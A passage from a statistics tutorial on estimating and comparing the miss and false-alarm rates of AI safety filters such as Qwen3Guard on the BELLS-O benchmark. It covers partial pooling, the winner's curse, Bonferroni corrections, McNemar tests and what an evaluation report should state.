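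The limit helped with Roberto Clemente, whom they had included because he was known to be an exceptional hitter. He hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats and .346 in the rest of the season. The James–Stein estimate was .290, and the limited one was .351. The limit hurt with Thurman Munson, who began at .178 and then hit .316. It kept his estimate closer to his unlucky start, at .218 instead of the James–Stein estimate of .244. So the limit improves the estimate when a class really is exceptional, but makes it worse when the class has only had an unusual sample. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) counts the rule among the best of those it compares, but notes that the user has to choose the limit, balancing accuracy near the common value against the largest possible error.

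Limiting how far pooling can move an estimate to 0.68 standard errors on the arcsine scale would leave the twelfth category at about 21% instead of 13.3%. The same limit would lower the CBRN estimate from 0.9% to 0.1%, which is the wrong direction for a safety claim. An evaluator who is mainly worried about false reassurance can apply the limit only when pooling lowers an estimate.

The safest choice for a few critical classes is not to pool them at all. The clinical software allows this for subgroups that researchers already expect to respond differently, such as patients with a biomarker linked to the drug's target. An evaluator of a filter might leave CBRN unpooled, or a language with little training data, but should decide before seeing the counts to avoid pooling a class only when that improves its result. It also makes sense to exclude a suspected outlier when fitting the prior for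 the other classes, so that it doesn't make that prior too wide. Without pooling, the twelfth category would keep its interval of 6.7% to 65%, and the evaluator would have to label more items to narrow it.

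## Turn the estimates into a decision and report them

A deployer usually wants to answer a specific question, such as whether the miss rate for CBRN is below 2%, so the estimates have to be turned into an answer. The results below use the *BELLS-O* counts for Qwen3Guard. Results that involve pooling also use the prior fitted to its eleven classes, Beta(1.03, 19.3).

### Decide whether a miss rate is below a limit

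Qwen3Guard missed none of the 100 CBRN requests, so the pooled posterior for its miss rate is Beta(1.03, 119.3), which gives about a 90% probability that the rate is below 2%. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound, which uses the CBRN data alone, is 2.95%, so by that standard we can't conclude that the rate is below 2%.

The bound is above 2% because a filter with a true miss rate of exactly 2% would pass a test of 100 requests without a miss 13% of the time, and a 95% guarantee allows only 5%. By contrast, the posterior probability is the chance that this filter's miss rate is below 2%, given the counts and the prior. It is 87% with a flat prior, 90% with the fitted prior and 96% with the Jeffreys prior. If the prior mean stays at 5.1%, the probability falls from 98% to 72% as $a+b$ increases from 5 to 45, the range consistent with the eleven counts.

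The exact bound drops below 2% after 149 requests without a miss. The pooled posterior reaches 95% probability after about 132, so pooling saves only about 17 requests here.

The probability that a deployer should require depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose the deployer can add a second, stricter check on chemistry questions. Leaving it out when the miss rate is above the limit costs $M$ in extra misses. Adding it when the rate is below the limit costs $F$ in false alarms. If $P$ is the probability that the rate is below the limit, the expected costs are $(1-P)M$ and $PF$, so leaving the check out is cheaper when

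$$P>\frac{M}{M+F}.$$

The usual 95% is right if $M$ is 19 times $F$. If $M$ is 99 times $F$, the deployer needs 99%. The pooled probability justifies leaving the check out when $M/F$ is at most about 9.5, but under the other priors above, that limit could be as low as 2.6 or higher than 60. A deployer who believes the ratio is around 10 should therefore test more CBRN requests instead of arguing about the prior.

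A limit of 2% also treats a miss rate of 2.1% the same as one of 20%. If each miss does about the same harm, the average of the posterior is more useful. At the pooled average of 0.86%, we expect 86 misses in 10,000 CBRN requests. A second check that catches half of them and wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless questions is worthwhile if one miss is at least about 23 times as harmful as one false alarm.

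### Find the worst class

Hate speech has the highest observed miss rate, 15%. The highest observed rate tends to be too high, because a class is more likely to rank first when its sample happens to contain unusually many misses. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. If all eleven classes had a true miss rate of 5.1%, the highest observed rate would average 8.8% and the lowest 1.9%.

Shrinkage corrects for the bias from picking the worst-looking class by moving the most extreme estimates furthest. The pooled estimate for hate speech is 13.3%, and if the true rates follow the fitted prior, it is right on average even for a class picked because it came out worst. Shrinkage can also change how classes rank when they differ in size. The hypothetical twelfth category from the last section, with 3 misses in 10, has twice the observed miss rate of the hate speech class but the same pooled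 estimate.

A ranking doesn't show how close the classes' error rates are. An evaluator can instead take draws from the posterior and count how often each class has the highest rate.

| Class | Observed rate | Pooled estimate | Probability of being worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 15% | 13.3% | 67% |
| Integrity and quality | 12% | 10.8% | 24% |
| Self-harm | 9% | 8.3% | 6% |
| Harmful manipulation | 7% | 6.7% | 1% |
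| Privacy | 7% | 6.7% | 1% |
| The other six together | 0–2% | 0.9–2.5% | under 0.1% |

A developer who can improve only one category should choose hate speech, though there is a one in three chance that another category is worse.

These probabilities depend on the prior. *Selective inference* methods instead aim for intervals that are reliable even when the data were used to choose the class, whatever the true rates are. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated 2,000 datasets and calculated an ordinary 90% interval for the candidate with the highest observed value. The interval contained that candidate's true value 89% of the time when the true differences between candidates were large, but less than 1% of the time when there were no differences.

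The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the allowed error by the number of classes. With eleven classes, it widens the exact interval for hate speech from 8.6–23.5% to 6.6–27.6%. All eleven intervals are then correct at once in at least 95% of samples, so the interval for the worst-looking class is correct at least that often. Comparing these intervals rules out only sexual content and CBRN as the worst class, a much more cautious conclusion than the table's.

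*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a less conservative correction. Candidates that are far behind barely affect it, and its interval approaches the ordinary one when one candidate is clearly ahead. It works even when the estimates are correlated. It can also produce a set of candidates that contains the true winner with a stated confidence. By a rough calculation, it would narrow the interval for hate speech by less than a percentage point, because several other classes have similar estimates.

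Both methods guarantee coverage averaged over which class comes out worst. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, where one candidate was far ahead, the 90% Bonferroni intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. An evaluator might therefore want the stated coverage to hold separately for each class, in the cases where that class is selected. Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, illustrate the difference with a county looking for its weakest school. The superintendent may accept a method that is right on average over the schools it could single out, but the staff of one school care about how often it is right when it singles out theirs.

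Hoff and Tokdar prove that, for normally distributed estimates, any interval that keeps that stronger guarantee for all possible true values has an infinite expected width. This happens because a narrow win gives little information about how large the winner's true value is. A hybrid method described in *Valuing Winners* (2026) limits the width by combining the correction for selection with a wide interval that is valid for all candidates, but its guarantee again holds only on average. An evaluator who can still collect data can more simply test a fresh random sample from the class that looked worst, as after adaptive labeling.

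### Does pooling replace corrections for multiple comparisons?

Eleven classes give 55 pairs to compare, and some pairs will look different by chance. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a hierarchical model already deals with this problem. Its partial pooling moves the estimates towards each other, whereas a Bonferroni correction widens the intervals without moving the estimates. Gelman and colleagues reject the usual aim of avoiding false positives when all the true values are equal, because in social science the true values almost never are. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong or greatly overstating its size.

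Their evidence includes a simulation based on the test-coaching results from eight schools. In 1,000 simulated datasets with small true differences, 7% of comparisons were significant under the classical analysis, and 63% of those had the right direction. Under the hierarchical model, only 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right direction. The classical analysis produced at least one significant difference in 47% of the datasets, and the hierarchical model did so in 5%.

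The simulation drew the true effects from a normal distribution, which the model also assumes. The result also depends on strong shrinkage. If $\sigma$ is the standard error of each class's own estimate and $\tau$ is the between-class spread, pooling multiplies the $z$-score of a difference (the difference divided by its standard error) by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\tau^2}}.$$

For the filter, this factor is about 0.91. The difference between self-harm (9 misses) and physical harm (2 misses) has a $z$-score of 2.2 without pooling and 2.0 with it. Both scores exceed the usual threshold of 1.96, but neither reaches the 3.3 that a Bonferroni correction for 55 pairs would require. Under the hierarchical model, the two classes therefore count as different, with a probability of about 98% that self-harm is worse.

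Gelman and colleagues would consider this a strength, since the model corrects heavily only when the groups look alike in the data. They accept that classical corrections make sense when most true differences are practically zero, as in some genetic studies. They also accept that their own approach needs exchangeable groups or a model of how the groups differ. Researchers who cite them don't always discuss these conditions. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret scientific claims, states that its multilevel models make separate corrections unnecessary.

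Hoff and Tokdar give the frequentist reply. As discussed earlier, pooled intervals achieve their stated coverage only on average, and coverage can be far too low for an outlying group, which is the kind of group people tend to select.

To protect against selection effects, a Bayesian interval needs a prior that describes the classes well. Some Bayesians argue that selection cannot matter, because the posterior already takes all the data into account. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) discusses a paradox in this view that Philip Dawid described in 1994. With a vague prior, the Bayesian interval is often practically the same as the ordinary one, which is invalid after selection.

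*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a case in which the usual posterior is wrong even though the prior is correct. Suppose evaluators publish a test only if it finds at least two misses. The usual posterior for a published test is right if each test concerns a new class with a new true rate. But if they repeat the test on one class until a single test finds at least two misses, the posterior has to account for the unpublished tests.

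For the filter, the hierarchical model is better for deciding which categories need work, because their true error rates clearly differ and the main risk is ranking them in the wrong order. Even with this model, a public claim about a class that someone picked because its result stood out needs a Bonferroni interval or a fresh sample.

### Estimate the error rate in live traffic

As before, the overall miss rate is $\sum_k w_k\theta_k$, where $w_k$ is the share of harmful traffic in class $k$. If $v_k$ is the variance of the estimate for class $k$, and the shares come from a random sample of $M$ harmful items, the variance of the overall estimate is approximately

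$$\sum_k w_k^2v_k+\frac1M\Bigl[\sum_k w_k\theta_k^2-\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\theta_k\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the miss rates, and the second is the uncertainty about the shares.

Suppose the twelfth category, with 3 misses in 10, makes up 5% of harmful traffic, and the other eleven split the rest equally. The overall miss rate is 6.3%. If the shares are known, its standard error is 0.95 percentage points, and the twelfth category contributes 58% of the variance. Testing 90 more items from that category would cut the standard error to about 0.65 points, while spreading 90 items over the other eleven would only cut it to 0.93. Estimating the shares from 500 harmful items would raise the original standard error from 0.95 to 1.00, so in this example uncertainty about the shares matters much less than uncertainty about the twelfth category's miss rate.

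The formula needs care when a class has no misses, because the usual estimate of $v_k$ is then zero. It also treats the class estimates as independent, but pooled estimates are dependent because they share a prior. Calculating $\sum_k w_k\theta_k$ for each posterior draw avoids both problems.

The shares should not come from flagged items alone. Classes that the filter often misses are underrepresented among them, so the overall miss rate would look too low.

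### Convert the error rates into the share of correct flags

Moderators want to know what share of the filter's flags are correct, which is its precision on live traffic. Suppose 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful. With Qwen3Guard's 5.1% miss rate, the filter would catch 949 of the 1,000 harmful requests. The number of false alarms among the 99,000 harmless requests is much less certain, because the filter flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in the test.

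| False-alarm rate used | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Average under a flat prior, 0.33% | 328 | 74% |
| Upper 95% limit, 1.3% | 1,287 | 42% |

Ovalle and colleagues found much higher error rates for the same filter on harder requests. At those rates, only about 3% of flags would be correct.

In *SITO*, 95.7% of the filter's flags were correct on English social-engineering messages, about half of which were harmful. If one message in 100 were harmful, about 18% of the flags would be correct at the same recall (92.5%) and false-alarm rate (4.3%).

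At such low prevalence, harmless test items matter more than harmful ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.11% or lower for 90% of its flags to be right. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 2,800 harmless requests with no false alarms.

### Compare two filters on the same items

If two filters classify the same requests, the ones that both catch or both miss reveal nothing about which filter is better. Only the *discordant* requests do, meaning those that one filter catches and the other misses. *McNemar's test* asks whether the discordant requests are divided more unevenly than coin tosses would be. If filter A alone catches $b$ of $N$ requests and filter B alone catches $c$, the difference in detection rates is $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error is

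$$\frac1N\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

Waibl and colleagues used this method on the 1,100 harmful requests.

| Qwen3Guard compared with | Only Qwen3Guard catches | Only the other catches | Difference, in points (95% interval) | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 34 | 12 | 2.0 (0.8 to 3.2) | 0.002 |
| ministral-3b | 46 | 25 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.4) | 0.018 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40 | 23 | 1.5 (0.1 to 3.0) | 0.044 |

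PolyGuard-Qwen and ministral-3b have the same average detection rate, 92.9%, but the evidence against PolyGuard-Qwen is stronger because it disagrees with Qwen3Guard less often than ministral-3b does. Treating the PolyGuard-Qwen and Qwen3Guard results as if they came from separate sets of requests would raise the standard error from 0.61 to 1.02 points and the $p$-value to about 0.05.

Waibl and colleagues compared all ten pairs of the five systems with the highest detection rates, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Only the first comparison in the table is significant at that threshold. If they had tested all 276 pairs of the 24 systems, the threshold would have been about 0.0002, and even that one would not have been significant.

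A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two filters are equally good. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) proposes a more informative summary. It compares two classifiers over many datasets and reports the probabilities that the first is better, that the second is better, and that they are practically equivalent, meaning that their accuracies are within one percentage point. Applying the same one-point limit to a single dataset, with a flat prior on the difference, gives a probability of about 78% that Qwen3Guard is better than gpt-oss-120b and 22% that they are practically equivalent. This weakly supports Qwen3Guard, and a deployer could reasonably choose on price.

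A single class may have too few discordant items for a useful comparison. Qwen3Guard missed none of the 100 CBRN requests, so another filter would have to miss at least six for an exact McNemar test to be significant at the 5% level. Larger sets can also have few discordant pairs. *SITO* compared a filter's verdicts on 238 English messages with those on their Ukrainian translations, and only 11 pairs were discordant, 4 in one direction and 7 in the other.

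Related items need a correction here too. In the jailbreak tests by Waibl and colleagues, two of the ten differences between the leading systems were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for disguised versions of the same request.

### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the results and see how much they depend on the evaluator's choices. This takes the following information:

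- **Counts.** Give the number of errors and items for each class, including items without a verdict. One system in *BELLS-O*, gpt-oss-20b, gave no usable verdict on 19.7% of the requests, and its detection rate of 62% leaves these out.
- **Sampling.** Explain where the items came from, who labeled them, whether some are near-copies of others, and what determined when testing stopped.
- **System.** Name the version, the settings and the date. Waibl and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's detection rate was 4.3 points lower than six months before, for reasons they could not identify.
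- **Model and prior.** State both, how the prior was chosen or fitted, and how the conclusions change under other plausible priors.
- **Estimates.** Print the pooled and unpooled estimates side by side, with the type of interval for each.
- **Comparisons.** Say how many classes or filters were compared, and which ones were chosen for attention after the results were known.

For the running example, a short report could read:

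> Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, in strict mode, classified 1,100 harmful requests (100 in each of 11 categories) and 300 harmless ones from *BELLS-O*. The requests are almost all in English and exclude borderline cases. People wrote some of them, and others came from public datasets or a language model. The filter returned a verdict on every request, missing 56 harmful ones (5.1%, 95% Wilson interval 3.9% to 6.6%) and flagging no harmless ones (one-sided 95% upper bound 1.0%). It missed none of the 100 CBRN requests, but the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.95%, so the test does not establish a CBRN miss rate below 2%. A beta-binomial model, with a Beta(1.03, 19.3) prior fitted to all 11 categories by the method of moments, estimates the CBRN miss rate at 0.9%, with a 90% probability that it is below 2%. Other plausible priors put that probability between 72% and 98%. Hate speech had the highest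 observed miss rate, 15 of 100 (6.6% to 27.6% after a Bonferroni correction for 11 categories). The same model estimates its miss rate at 13.3%, with a 67% probability that hate speech has the highest true miss rate of the 11 categories. These results may not hold for ambiguous or disguised requests or for other languages, and the overall miss rate assumes that all 11 categories are equally common.
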